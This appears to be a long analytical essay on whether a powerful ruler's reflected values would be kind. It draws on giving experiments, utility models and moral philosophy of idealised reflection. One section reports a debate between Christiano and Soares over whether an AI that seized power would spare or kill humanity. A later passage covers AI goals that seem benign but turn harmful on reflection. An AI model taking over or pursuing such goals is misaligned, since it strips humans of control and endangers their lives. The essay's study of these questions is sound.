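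Other writers came closer to the case of a bad man. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* describes people as more lazy than evil. They will make a small effort to reduce suffering, and technology keeps shrinking the effort required. In the model, this means that helping others takes fewer resources, which can lead even a ruler with straight-line wants to give. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* adds that people's amoral preferences tend to concern their own lives rather than how matter is arranged across the universe, so nearly everyone can get what they want.

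*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* explicitly applies this kind of reasoning to a ruler whom readers consider wicked. Clear earlier statements of that version are hard to find. Habryka uses it against the worry that a ruler would cause vast suffering as a by-product of some other project. A ruler would need only a tiny amount of care to choose a design that avoided the suffering, and Habryka doubts that anyone with an intact mind has none. Weak concern is most likely to be enough in this case, because the ruler gains nothing from the suffering and gives up very little to prevent it.

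### Whether a ruler runs out of things to want

Others get nearly everything only if the ruler's own wants level off. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* objects that people could have, or develop, selfish wants that grow with their resources, such as a desire to collect galaxies like stamps. It also points out that billionaires give a barely larger fraction of their wealth to charity than the middle class does. If their own wants levelled off and their concern for others didn't, that fraction should rise steeply with wealth. A roughly constant fraction fits the case in which both are logarithmic. But billionaires have rivals, and their wealth protects them in ways an unchallenged ruler wouldn't need, so their giving may understate how much he would give.

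In *More on Altruism*, the economist David Friedman describes a related test from Howard Margolis. Someone earns $100,000 a year and gives $10,000 of it to the Red Cross, purely because they value what happens to the people it helps. They then get a $10,000 raise. The Red Cross helps so many people that another $10,000 barely changes how much good a further dollar does. If $90,000 was the right amount to spend on themselves before, it still is, and the whole raise should go to the Red Cross. Margolis objects that donors don't behave like this. Perhaps they want to feel that they have done their part, and giving a customary fraction is enough for that. A ruler with the same motive might give away a hundredth of the universe and consider that generous.

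Thane Ruthenis objects that a selfish ruler might store nearly everything to prolong his own life, which is another way for wants to keep growing. Suppose the ruler has a million units of resources, and 100 a year give him all the comfort he can use. If he had one year to live, he would have no use for the other 999,900. But if he can live for as long as his supplies last, a million units give him ten thousand years, and every 100 he gives away shortens his life by a year. If the last year is worth as much to him as the first, each additional 100 units is again worth as much as the 100 before, and he gives nothing, even though he lives modestly and most of his stores sit unused at any given moment.

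Ruthenis adds that if the only other people are the ruler's small court, any terror he inflicts on them would be on about the same scale as anything good, so the total could be worse than an empty universe. Even if it were slightly better, it would contain astronomically less good than the resources could have supported, and Ruthenis doubts that it would be an obvious improvement on human extinction.

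Habryka replied that the vast majority of people want children, and want their children to have children, and that this alone would eventually fill the cosmos. He granted that people can differ but thought the preference close to universal. If he is right, the ruler's descendants would populate the cosmos even if the ruler had no concern for strangers.

The reply depends on how many children people want. A population averaging 2.2 children per couple grows a billionfold in about 220 generations, while one averaging a single child per couple never exceeds twice its original size, even if nobody dies. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that family sizes have fallen greatly over the last two hundred years, and estimates that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four. People also grew much richer over that period,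 so the wish for children does not obviously grow with the means to support them. Christiano also thought self-interest was unlikely to lead people to create as many others as they could.

A ruler who wants to live forever also has limited resources, so each grandchild he supports shortens his own life by years, and he may come to see grown heirs as rivals. Many parents would accept this for a child they know, but it is less clear that they would keep accepting it for the thousandth generation. The ruler could avoid that decision by giving each of his children a few stars and letting them provide for their own descendants, which seems likely of anyone who loves their children.

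### What people choose when giving has a price

Experiments can help determine the shape of people's preferences, because people with linear preferences respond to a change in the cost of giving quite differently from people with logarithmic ones. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student, who had no say in the division. Each token was worth one to four points, often more to one student than to the other, and each point paid 10 cents. Giving the other student one point cost between a quarter of a point and four points. Each student made eight or eleven choices, and the experimenters picked one at random to pay out.

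GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, tests whether a set of choices could all come from one stable ranking. Someone who picks A when B is available, and later picks B when A would have cost less, fails it. The students' giving was consistent enough to be described by such rankings. Only 18 of them broke this or a related rule, and only three did so seriously, whereas 78 per cent of simulated people choosing at random over eight budgets broke the rules.

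The students' giving followed different patterns. Forty of them, or 22.7 per cent, kept everything at every price. Another 25 always made the two payoffs equal. Eleven gave each token to whoever would get more from it, as the straight-line form predicts for someone who weighs the other person as heavily as himself. The rest came close to one of these patterns. Sorting everyone by the nearest pattern, Andreoni and Miller classed 47 per cent as selfish, 30 per cent as equalisers and 22 per cent as maximisers of the total.

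Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected far more choices from each person. Their 76 Berkeley undergraduates each made 50 decisions by clicking on a graph, with the cost of giving and the sum at stake changing at random. Twenty students, or 26 per cent, were perfectly selfish. On average, the whole group passed on about 19 per cent of the tokens. For the 45 students who gave something and chose consistently enough, the economists fitted a formula that covers a range of shapes:

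*[αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

Here *α* is the weight on oneself, and *ρ* sets the shape of the function. When *ρ* is close to 1, the person has nearly linear preferences and sends money wherever it goes furthest. When it is close to 0, the person spends a constant share on others, as when both terms are logarithmic. When it is far below 0, the person insists on equality.

Two of the 45 were close to straight lines, five to constant shares and two to strict equality. Another 22 fell between straight lines and constant shares, so they kept a larger share as giving became more expensive, and 14 fell between constant shares and equality. The published version, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), added an experiment with two recipients. This separates how people trade their own gains against others' from how they trade one stranger's gains against another's, and a ruler would have to make both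 kinds of trade.

These results are evidence against treating either straight lines or constant shares as the normal human case. They are much weaker evidence about a ruler with a tiny weight on others and a vast fortune. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, giving the other person a point always meant giving up at least a quarter of a point, so a student with straight-line wants and a weight of 0.01 would have kept every token. The quarter of students classed as perfectly selfish may therefore include people with weak concern for others as well as people with none.

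The experiments also could not show whether the share people give rises with wealth, as it does when their own wants level off but their concern for others does not. When giving and keeping paid the same, Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 24.5 per cent of six dollars and 23 per cent of ten. The two sums differ by only four dollars, so the similar shares are little evidence of what happens across large differences in wealth. The formula that both teams fitted also assumes that the share stays the same at every level of wealth, so fitting it could not have revealed a rise.

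Estimates of how much weight people give to others depend on how quickly the economist assumes people's own wants level off. Gauriot, Heger and Slonim (2020), in *Altruism or diminishing marginal utility?*, used simulations to show that the usual assumptions can badly bias the measured strength of altruism. A student who gives away three dollars may care a lot about the recipient, or may care only a little and have little use for another three dollars.

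The share that others receive depends heavily on how quickly extra resources lose value. If the value of an extra unit, to the ruler or to others, is proportional to 1/*x^γ* instead of 1/*x*, the ruler gives others *a^(1/γ)* units for each unit he keeps. With a weight of 0.01, they get about 1 per cent of the total when *γ* is 1, about 9 per cent when it is 2, and a hundredth of 1 per cent when it is one half. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* estimates this curvature from people's answers to hypothetical choices. Its median values run from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on the kind of choice, and are highest where altruism is involved. High curvature would favour the recipients, but the people answering were imagining ordinary incomes, and nobody knows whether the same curvature applies to the resources of a galaxy.

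### A trillionth of kindness in a machine

Christiano made a related argument about AI in 2023, in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a post by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Soares had argued that an AI would not automatically value other kinds of minds. Christiano accepted that, but he objected to the further suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms. He defined kindness as the fraction of its resources that a mind would spend on helping weak existing creatures get what they want. He thought that humanity as a whole would spend well over a millionth on this. A trillionth might be enough for an AI to leave people alone, since sparing them would take so little of its resources.

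Christiano found it odd to be confident that an AI would have no kindness of this sort, since humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, have some. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

Soares agreed that a trillionth of the resources, spent in precisely the right way, would give people now alive a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that the AI would spend it that way. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same five dollars could help the fish rise to something greater and learn the meaning of friendship, a change the fish might not appreciate. A small concern for others can fail to satisfy their preferences because another use of the same resources looks better, and having more resources doesn't solve that problem.

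Christiano answered that ordinary people consult the creatures they are trying to help, and try something else if those creatures hate the plan. He thought some utilitarians might improve people in ways that those people considered as bad as murder, but he considered this peculiar to utilitarians. Another commenter, who was less sure about ordinary people, said he liked chickens, wished them well and would spend much of what he owned to end factory farming, but would not mind a future without chickens.

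Habryka also took part, and his comments are relevant to what he later wrote about rulers. He doubted that people would, after reflection, value respecting the preferences of weak creatures simply because they exist. He thought he would probably end up caring about all possible minds, without favouring those alive in 2022. Christiano did not believe that humanity would discard 99 per cent of its kindness to existing creatures if it had time to think.

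If Habryka is right about this, the share a ruler gives to others, whether 1 per cent or 99 per cent, might all go to new and happier beings, leaving the present population with nothing. That could still be far better than an empty universe, but nearly everyone now alive would find it unacceptable. In the model, resources for new beings and resources for the present population both count as resources for others.

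### The same sum with cruelty in it

One commenter in the thread asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness couldn't also have a trillionth part of other human-like wishes, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering or exercising arbitrary power. The commenter thought that, from a selfish point of view, it might be better to be killed. Christiano replied that he found it entirely plausible for an AI to care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and that he had been arguing only against the idea that it wouldn't care either way. That is a fair reply about AI, but the argument about rulers still has a gap, because the mathematics is the same whether or not the small motive is kind.

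Suppose the ruler can also spend *z* units on making his enemies suffer, and gives this a weight *c* of 0.001, a tenth of the weight he gives to everyone else's good. His satisfaction becomes *ln x + a ln(1 + y) + c ln(1 + z)*. With a thousand units or less, he leaves his enemies alone. With a million, he spends about 9,890 on other people's good and 988 on cruelty. Wealth lets him act on a faint malice as well as a faint sympathy, so a man whose cruelty never showed while he was poor may start to act on it. The deliberate torment could matter more than the comfort he provides, even though he spends only a tenth as much on it.

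When both motives are linear, as in *ln x + ay + cz*, a person spends the whole surplus on the stronger one. Suppose a man with 1,000,000 units puts a weight of 0.010 on others' good and 0.011 on his enemies' suffering. He keeps about 91 units and spends the other 999,909 on cruelty. If the second weight were 0.009, he would spend nothing on cruelty. Predicting what he would do therefore requires knowing which weight is larger, and nobody could measure so small a difference.

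People will sometimes pay to make someone else worse off. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of their students fixed allocations of tokens and let them set the value of every token, from nothing to 10 cents. In one choice, the student held 10 tokens and the other person held 130, so lowering the value by a cent cost the student 10 cents and the other person $1.30. Eight of the 34 lowered the value in at least one of the choices where the other person was ahead, and one lowered it to zero. They rarely did so when they were ahead, and those cuts were mostly small. Andreoni and Miller call this jealousy, which seems right, but a ruler who owned everything would have nobody to be jealous of. The choices are therefore better evidence that small hostile motives are fairly common than that they would persist without the circumstances that provoke them.

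The outcome also depends on whether the ruler's cruelty or his concern for others levels off. His cruelty levels off if he wants revenge only on the enemies he already has, as Habryka expects of most people. Suppose his wish for his enemies to suffer is as strong as his wish for his own comfort but levels off, while his faint concern for others, weighted at 0.01, does not. He then keeps 100 units, spends 99 on revenge, and leaves 999,801 for everyone else.

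With the two motives exchanged, a man cares as much about other people as about himself, but his kindness is satisfied once the people he knows are comfortable. He spends 99 units on them. If he also has a faint taste for suffering that no amount satisfies, he spends the remaining 999,801 units on that.

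## What reflection does to kindness and to hatred

The model of a ruler with a galaxy held his motives fixed. It turned a weight of 0.01 on other people's good into a share of his resources, but extrapolation could change that weight before he used any of them. Learning and self-examination might raise it or cut it to zero, and might do either to the weight he puts on his enemies' suffering. Habryka's argument depends on sympathy lasting, and it is stronger if hatred fades. These two predictions are separate, and some of the reasons to expect hatred to fade are also reasons to expect sympathy to fade.

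### Motives that rest on a mistake

Much hatred depends on a factual claim. Someone may hate a minority because he believes that it lost his country a war, and he would lose that reason if he learned that the belief was false. The blogger who replied to Habryka in May 2026 granted that even Hitler, with a perfect understanding of economics, sociology and psychology, might have realised that what he blamed on the Jews had other causes, and felt embarrassed. One commenter expected most religious and political enmities to end this way, because most belief systems make claims about the world or about people that knowledge can correct.

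Another commenter applied the idea to what look like mere tastes. A man who wants to eat at a Chinese restaurant stops wanting to go when he hears that it is closed, and nobody thinks his values have changed. If a dish gives him food poisoning, he may stop finding it delicious. The commenter argued that Hitler may have enjoyed feeling superior, but whether he was superior is a question of fact, and he could have found out. The blogger doubted that this would be enough. People often start drinking beer or coffee to fit in and end up liking it for itself, so a person might also keep hating after the original cause is gone because he enjoys it.

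Ordinary experience gives the blogger some support. People who fear spiders often stay afraid after learning that the ones in their house are harmless. Most of them would gladly lose the fear, though, and extrapolation is supposed to give people more control over themselves, so it might remove the fear. It seems less likely to remove a man's contempt if he enjoys it and doesn't want to lose it.

A third commenter's argument rested more on safety than on knowledge. The commenter expected anger and defensiveness to fade once a ruler had left a life of pressure and scarcity, with each calmer thought making the next one easier. This is plausible for hatred that began as fear, but the change would come slowly, through living in those safer conditions. It is unclear whether a procedure that only adds information would have the same effect.

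Knowledge can remove kindness in the same way. In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, Carlsmith examined the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after ideal reflection. One of his examples is Alfred, who wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is a simple robot that feels nothing, and if Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo. Similarly, a ruler might love his people because he thinks they are braver than other nations and adore him, and stop loving them when he learns that they are ordinary and that half of them despise him. Habryka counted love of country as evidence of decency, but some of that love may rest on beliefs as false as the ones behind the hatred.

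Some affection survives learning the truth, since parents often go on loving a child after learning the worst about them. The optimistic argument therefore holds only if hatred depends on error more often than affection does. Butler's account of resentment, in which people imagine or exaggerate injuries, gives a reason to expect this, but nobody has measured the difference.

Argument could also wear away a love that involves no factual mistake. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought ask the reader to imagine buying a partner a birthday present. After countless years of ethical reflection, the reader might no longer be able to justify giving the partner's interests special importance. A person who cares a little about everyone might then spend the money on strangers. A ruler who cares only about his family and friends could respond to the same argument by extending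 his concern to everyone else. He could also conclude that his attachment to the few was never justified, and let it go.

### The wish to be a better person

Yudkowsky also found hope in people's wish to be better than they are. He used "human" for what we are and "humane" for what we, being human, wish we were. An imagined objector tells him that other people are "no-good rotten bastards" and asks why their extrapolated volitions would be any better. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who calls people rotten is comparing them with something nicer, and that a human brain produced that idea. People who worry about extrapolation usually picture a dreadful outcome and recoil from it. Yudkowsky's procedure is meant to follow the part of the mind that recoils rather than the part that imagined the outcome.

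This is a good answer to someone who despairs of the whole species. It is much weaker when only one person's volition counts, because it shows only that some people have the standard, not that everyone does. The disgust a reader feels when imagining a ruler's torture chamber is in the reader's brain. If the ruler looks at the same chamber with satisfaction, his extrapolation has no such disgust to start from.

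Yudkowsky thought a similar problem could arise even if humanity as a whole were extrapolated. He suggested that perhaps only 20 per cent of people are nice or would become so, which might be enough to account for all the famous cases of niceness. He thought ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80 per cent from voting themselves into hell. But they might let anyone with computing power use it as they please, even to create innocent minds and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. He considered this a real possibility but still refused to rig the procedure to prevent it. The programmers could only switch the system off and try again, perhaps by extrapolating an idealised human being with an initial push towards altruism. He would allow them about three attempts.

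The wish to be better also has to favour kindness, and it doesn't always. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is stealing from Jim's owner. He pities Jim, but he wishes he were a better boy and thinks a better boy would turn Jim in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in 1974 to show that a person's sympathies can be better than his morality. A procedure that made Huck more like the boy he wishes he were would lead him to turn Jim in. But if it first taught him more about slavery and the arguments used to defend it, he would probably change his mind about what a good boy does.

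Carlsmith describes the reverse case, in which Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, and Carlsmith asks why, since both are only desires. If the desire about desires always wins, Harriet loses her cruelty, but Huck also loses his pity. If the stronger desire wins, Huck may keep his pity, but Harriet may also keep her cruelty. A rule based only on how strong a desire is, or on whether it is about other desires, won't reliably protect kindness in both of them, because it doesn't take into account what the desire is for.

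### The ideally coherent Caligula

A person who has corrected every factual mistake and settled every inner conflict might still be cruel. In 1999 the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty, who aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible and is perfectly consistent about it. Sharon Street discussed him in 2009 as one of her "ideally coherent eccentrics". This Caligula has no false beliefs about his victims, has no wish to be gentler, and would choose the same life again however long he thought about it.

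A sadist is hard to argue with. If you tell him that torture hurts, he agrees, and that is why he does it. He never thought his victims deserved it, so proof of their innocence changes nothing. He would hate to be tortured himself, but he isn't being inconsistent, because he believes only that his own pain is bad. Every argument that might move him includes a premise about what is worth wanting, and he rejects that premise. Hume made the general point in his *Treatise*, where he said it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

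Gibbard was replying to Christine Korsgaard, one of the Kantian philosophers who deny that such a person is possible. In her view, anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, meaning their capacity to choose ends, and consistency then requires them to value it in everyone else. If she is right, Caligula has contradicted himself. But he could reply that he wants things without first deciding that he is valuable. Or he could value himself for being Caligula, a reason that doesn't apply to anyone else.

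Other philosophers accept that he is possible but hold that he is wrong, because some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. This would help his victims only if discovering his error would motivate him to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a problem under both of the main views about moral motivation. If believing that something is wrong always makes people less willing to do it, they may avoid learning moral facts that would require them to give something up. If it doesn't, they may learn the facts and carry on as before.

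Street argues that a person's reasons depend on that person's own attitudes, so she has to accept that Caligula may have reason to torture. According to a reader's comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of her reply is that we should set certain linguistic intuitions aside. The phrase "a reason to torture" may sound wrong to nearly everyone, but that does not show that Caligula has made a mistake.

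Gibbard's Caligula shows that information and consistency do not guarantee kindness, but the example doesn't show how many people would end up like him. The real Caligula, if the Roman historian Suetonius can be trusted, adored his sister and was terrified of thunder. Reflection would have had to settle conflicts among his many desires, whereas Gibbard's Caligula has only one desire and therefore no sympathy to keep or lose. The counterexample to the premise that sympathy lasts would be a man who begins with both sympathy and cruelty and becomes consistent by giving up the sympathy, though he could become just as consistent by giving up the cruelty.

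### Whether fully rational people would agree

Michael Smith, a philosopher at Princeton, offered the best-known argument that reason favours one side. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if nobody could fault their desires by argument. This would require them to know the relevant facts about means and ends, imagine vividly what they want, and have general desires that fit together into a unified whole.

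Two people could pass all these tests and still want different things. Smith therefore also required the desires to be ones on which every possible ideal reasoner would converge. He expected convergence as the influence of religion declined and people became better at critical thinking, because they would drop moral claims that the arguments didn't support and their desires would change with their beliefs. On this account, Caligula's desire fails because other ideal reasoners would not share it.

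Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) called this argument for convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modelled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. One concludes that we should produce the most good overall, and the other that we should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. Each has examined the other's starting points and found what seem to him good grounds for rejecting them. Smith couldn't identify the ideal reasoner as the one who began from the truth about what is desirable, because he was using convergence among ideal reasoners to establish that truth. In his earlier book he had tried to exclude people guilty of arrogance or group-think, but he now concedes that he could not identify them without assuming the right answer.

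*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* attacks the same condition with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, a successful criminal who doesn't accept that he must avoid harming people outside his own organisation. Smith's account requires full agreement, so if even one such criminal could be fully rational, there would be no moral facts. Anyone forecasting what real rulers would want also needs to know how common such dissenters are.

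Smith now defends a narrower form of convergence, starting from what it is to be an agent. For some kinds of thing, what they are determines what counts as a good one. A good parasite, for example, lives successfully off its host. An agent is something that finds out about the world and acts on its desires, so it too can be better or worse at what it does. An ideal agent reliably does what he has most reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances were somewhat different.

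Two obstacles could prevent this. The agent's desires may change over time, so that he sabotages his later self, and other people may get in his way. Smith argues that agents are most secure when they all have two desires. One is for everybody to have the ability to gain knowledge and act on their desires. The other is not to interfere when people use that ability, unless what they want requires interfering with someone else. Because of this exception, a sadist cannot demand to be left alone with his victim. Smith concludes that these desires are part of what makes an agent ideal, and that a person without them is open to criticism however consistent he may be.

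A ruler with an obedient and very powerful AI is an awkward case for this argument. Smith admits that an agent could also be safe from interference because he is strong enough to dominate everyone else, but he considers this safety fragile, since the agent could easily have been weaker. Yet this ruler would have less to fear from other people than anyone in history. Caligula could also ask why he should care about being an ideal agent. It would not trouble him to hear that he was a poor parasite, and it may not trouble him to hear that he is a poor agent in Smith's sense.

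Smith and Street disagree about what can count as a flaw in an agent. Smith needs to assume that lacking a desire to help is a defect, as ignorance is. Street needs to assume that only a person's own attitudes, once informed and coherent, can set the standard for that person. Someone designing an extrapolation procedure would have to take a side. If the procedure treats indifference to others as a defect and repairs it, the procedure itself makes everyone want to help. If it repairs only ignorance and inconsistency, Smith's new argument gives no reason to expect a kind result.

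### How much human similarity guarantees

Habryka's argument requires only that most human beings end up somewhere decent, not that all possible minds converge. Human beings have a great deal in common, and Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary reason for this in "The Psychological Unity of Humankind" (2008). Complex mental machinery depends on many genes working together. If it needed six genes, and each were present in a tenth of the population independently of the others, only one person in a million would have all six. Natural selection can hardly favour something that almost never works, so complex adaptations have to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually, and people therefore do not differ fundamentally in their emotional equipment.

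The argument supports the claim that nearly everyone has some capacity for sympathy. It is much weaker evidence about what they would want after reflection, because people also share anger and the desire for revenge. Single genes, injuries and upbringing can still affect how strong each of these traits is. Extrapolation starts from those strengths, and a small initial difference could matter a good deal by the end.

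Carlsmith raises this difficulty in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) by applying Yudkowsky's reasoning about machines to people. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with false beliefs about the world will find that its predictions fail, but that nothing comparable corrects its goals. Many different sets of goals can be stable on reflection, so an AI that behaves well in familiar cases may want something terrible once it has thought its goals through. Carlsmith asks why this would not also apply to people, since they too have half-consistent impulses and start from different places. He describes Yudkowsky as having some trust in human hearts, but calls the idea that most people would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

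He borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the train lines from Balboa Park to West Oakland all follow the same route. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, people who want as much happiness as possible and people who want as little suffering as possible can agree on almost everything a charity does today. With unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with happiness, while the second might prefer it empty.

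MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why present agreement may break down. People with different values all want health and wealth because these are useful for almost anything, but they may disagree once everyone has plenty and must decide how to use it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it could drive their views apart, as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. Future technology would widen these differences by letting people remake their own minds or take advice from AI systems with different characters.

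Social pressure also makes people look more alike than they are. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the federal government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Pressure of this kind can change what people sincerely believe. A ruler whom nobody can punish or refuse to trade with faces no such pressure, so he might lose any decency that depends on other people's disapproval.

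MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and bringing it about. They disagree, but they are asking whether the future would be close to the best possible. They think a small error about which experiences are worth having could lose most of the value. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, which is a great loss but still much better than nothing.

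Disagreement after reflection is strong evidence that the future a ruler chose would be far from what the reader would want, but weaker evidence that it would be worse than an empty universe. People could come to hold very different values without any of them favouring torture. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do far better than an AI that makes paperclips. But if nothing keeps a person sympathetic as he reflects, he could lose his sympathy as easily as any other value he started with.

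### Learning first or locking first

The blogger who allowed that knowledge might cure Hitler also described how he could become incurable. Suppose Hitler gains control over his own mind before he learns anything new. He notices that people's values drift as they learn, and worries that this might make him more like the Jews, so he fixes his Nazi ideals in place. Nothing he learns afterward can change them. The same man therefore ends up with opposite considered wishes, depending on whether he first gains knowledge or control over his mind.

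The blogger saw a difficulty with the seemingly obvious remedy of putting knowledge first. A person who reasons badly can absorb any number of facts and notice only those that suit him. He would have to become more rational before the facts could help him, and that would already alter his mind. Any procedure therefore has to make some changes before he knows everything, and someone has to choose them.

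Kindness is open to the same danger, even if nobody ever decides to abandon it. In one of Alexander's thought experiments, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him very slightly more willing to commit murder. Accepting looks worthwhile, given how much good the money could do. The pill makes him mind murder a little less, so taking the next one looks even more worthwhile. He could continue until he was a killer who was glad to have taken every pill.

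One commenter replied to the Hitler example that nobody should ever turn a means into an end. If Hitler hated the Jews only because he thought they were conspiring to cause disasters, his hatred was a means to other goals. Making it permanent would turn it into a new goal that competed with those, and he would do worse by their standard. Suppose a ruler is 90 per cent sure that a minority is sabotaging the harvest. He reckons that he would gain 10 points by expelling them if they are guilty and lose 20 if they are innocent, because they grow much of the food. If he commits himself to expelling them now, he can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points. If he can find out the truth first without losing any points, he will expel them only if they are guilty, and can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9, so he should want to find out if he cares only about the harvest.

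The answer changes if he wants them gone for its own sake. Expelling them is worth 10 points to him whether or not they are guilty. If he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that learning more would make him fond enough of them to let them stay, learning reduces his expected score, by his present standard, from 10 to 8. He therefore has a reason to refuse to learn more and, if he fears that someone will teach him anyway, a reason to make his hatred permanent. The commenter's reply works for hatred that is really a means to something else, in people who know that it is. Fred, who hated Steve first and found his reasons later, would not have known which kind of hatred he had.

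The same commenter added that locking in people's basic goals would be pointless because those goals are already about as fixed as the brain allows, so someone who likes lasagne at twenty will probably like it at sixty. That is reasonable for ordinary lives, but it doesn't apply to people who expect to live for thousands of years and be able to edit their own minds.

The blogger thought that kind people would use self-control to stay kind, while people who care about nobody would see no reason to start caring. One optimist accepted the second part but pointed out that callous people also want to be free to have new thoughts, some of which might lead them to care. The optimist found it strange to freeze one's values, especially with a trusted AI available to explain the risks. A respondent could imagine religious believers doing this to make sure they never lost their faith, and would probably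 adopt a partial safeguard. If the respondent's future self ever filled the universe with torture chambers, the mind should return to its present state and reflect again. The safeguard would have to be open to revision, because an ancient Roman who allowed no shocking changes would never have abolished slavery. A cruel man could use the same safeguard to avoid becoming compassionate.

One commenter gave a different reply, arguing that the worry misunderstands CEV, which was meant to cover every path a person's reflection might take. If Hitler becomes kind on some paths and stays murderous on others, his volition has a wide spread, in Yudkowsky's sense, and the AI should act only on what the paths have in common. Such a volition would give the AI very little authority to hurt anyone. The commenter admitted that Yudkowsky had not explained how to weigh conflicting paths.

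If somebody builds the system to be cautious, it would not act on the cruel part of Hitler's extrapolated volition. That is a real protection, but it doesn't show that his extrapolated volition is kind. And a ruler who reflects in person, as Habryka imagines, follows only one of the possible paths of reflection. He and everyone else have to live with the consequences of whichever of his powers comes first.

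### Choosing among a person's possible selves

A rule for picking the right path of reflection would settle the matter, but Carlsmith explains in a 2021 essay why one is hard to find. Giving the person full information is less neutral than it sounds, because it leaves open the order in which he learns things and whether every effect of learning counts as insight. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, who then believe it opened their eyes. An altruist who hears about the book beforehand may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, and no further fact seems to decide whether he or the readers are right.

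The effect of reflection on cruelty depends a good deal on whether being informed includes vividly imagining the victim's suffering. A torturer may know only as an abstract fact that his victim is in agony. If the procedure made him feel something close to that agony, it might put many torturers off, although Gibbard's Caligula would presumably enjoy torture more for understanding it better. Carlsmith asks what justifies adding empathy or vividness beyond the facts, and why we should trust what a person wants when he is calm over what he wants when he is worked up. A designer who adds empathy or vividness is making a value judgement that the ruler may not share.

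The designer could instead let each person reflect in the way he prefers. That respects the ruler, but he might prefer a method that never exposes him to the other side. Asking which method he would prefer after ideal reflection is circular, since the method was supposed to define ideal reflection. Checking that he approves of the method afterward doesn't help much either, because someone whom a captor had brainwashed into cruelty could look back on the brainwashing as the moment he learned the truth.

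Carlsmith thinks a person's possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal and still agree in rejecting some things. He is confident that none of the remotely plausible idealised versions of himself would want to torture cats. For someone like that, the order of learning and the choice of method affect which good things he pursues, but do not make him cruel. For the Hitler of the blogger's example, the choice of method decides whether he is cruel at all. The premise that sympathy survives reflection is therefore most secure for people like Carlsmith in this respect. Philosophy cannot establish how many rulers are among them, because that is a question about psychology.

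A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the murderous wizard from Harry Potter. Carlsmith replied that his friend was free to reject that self, along with the parts of him that had produced it, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to. A cruel ruler who learned that reflection would make him gentle would be equally free to reject his gentle self.

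## Kinds of cruelty and whether they would outlast reflection

Whether a cruel ruler would still want to hurt people after reflection depends a good deal on why he hurts them now. Suppose six rulers, for different reasons, have each locked a journalist in a freezing cell. The prisoners suffer equally, but different things would persuade the rulers to release them, and one ruler might never be persuaded.

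### Six reasons to keep a man in a cell

One ruler holds a man in the cold only to keep a story about a rigged election out of the newspapers, and would release him tomorrow if he had an easier way to stay in office. Habryka thinks that much of what looks like wickedness in leaders is harm used in this way, as a means to something else. He draws on *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), in which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that a leader who depends on a small circle of supporters has to buy them off and crush rivals, whatever he would prefer. If an obedient AI kept the ruler safe, he would no longer need such a circle and could stop harming people. Having more resources would not make him want to do more harm either, unless hurting more people got him more of something else he wanted.

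A commenter objected that many people come to value ruthlessness itself and would defend it. Habryka expected reflection to undo most of this, because people get bored, imagine how things might have gone differently, and try not to base their values on accidents. That seems right about a man who finds his own brutality tiresome, but it is less convincing about one who is proud of it and thinks gentler men are fools.

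Another ruler hates this particular journalist. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* distinguishes hatred from anger. The angry man wants the offender to suffer for what he did and to feel it, whereas the hater wants him to cease to exist and doesn't mind whether he feels anything. A pure hater would have the journalist shot. Most people who hate someone probably want some of both. Their hatred may rest on a false belief about the person, or on a fear that would fade if they were safe, but Aristotle thought that time does not cure hatred as it does anger. Hatred of one man runs out of targets quickly, but hatred of a whole class, such as thieves or informers (Aristotle's examples), may not.

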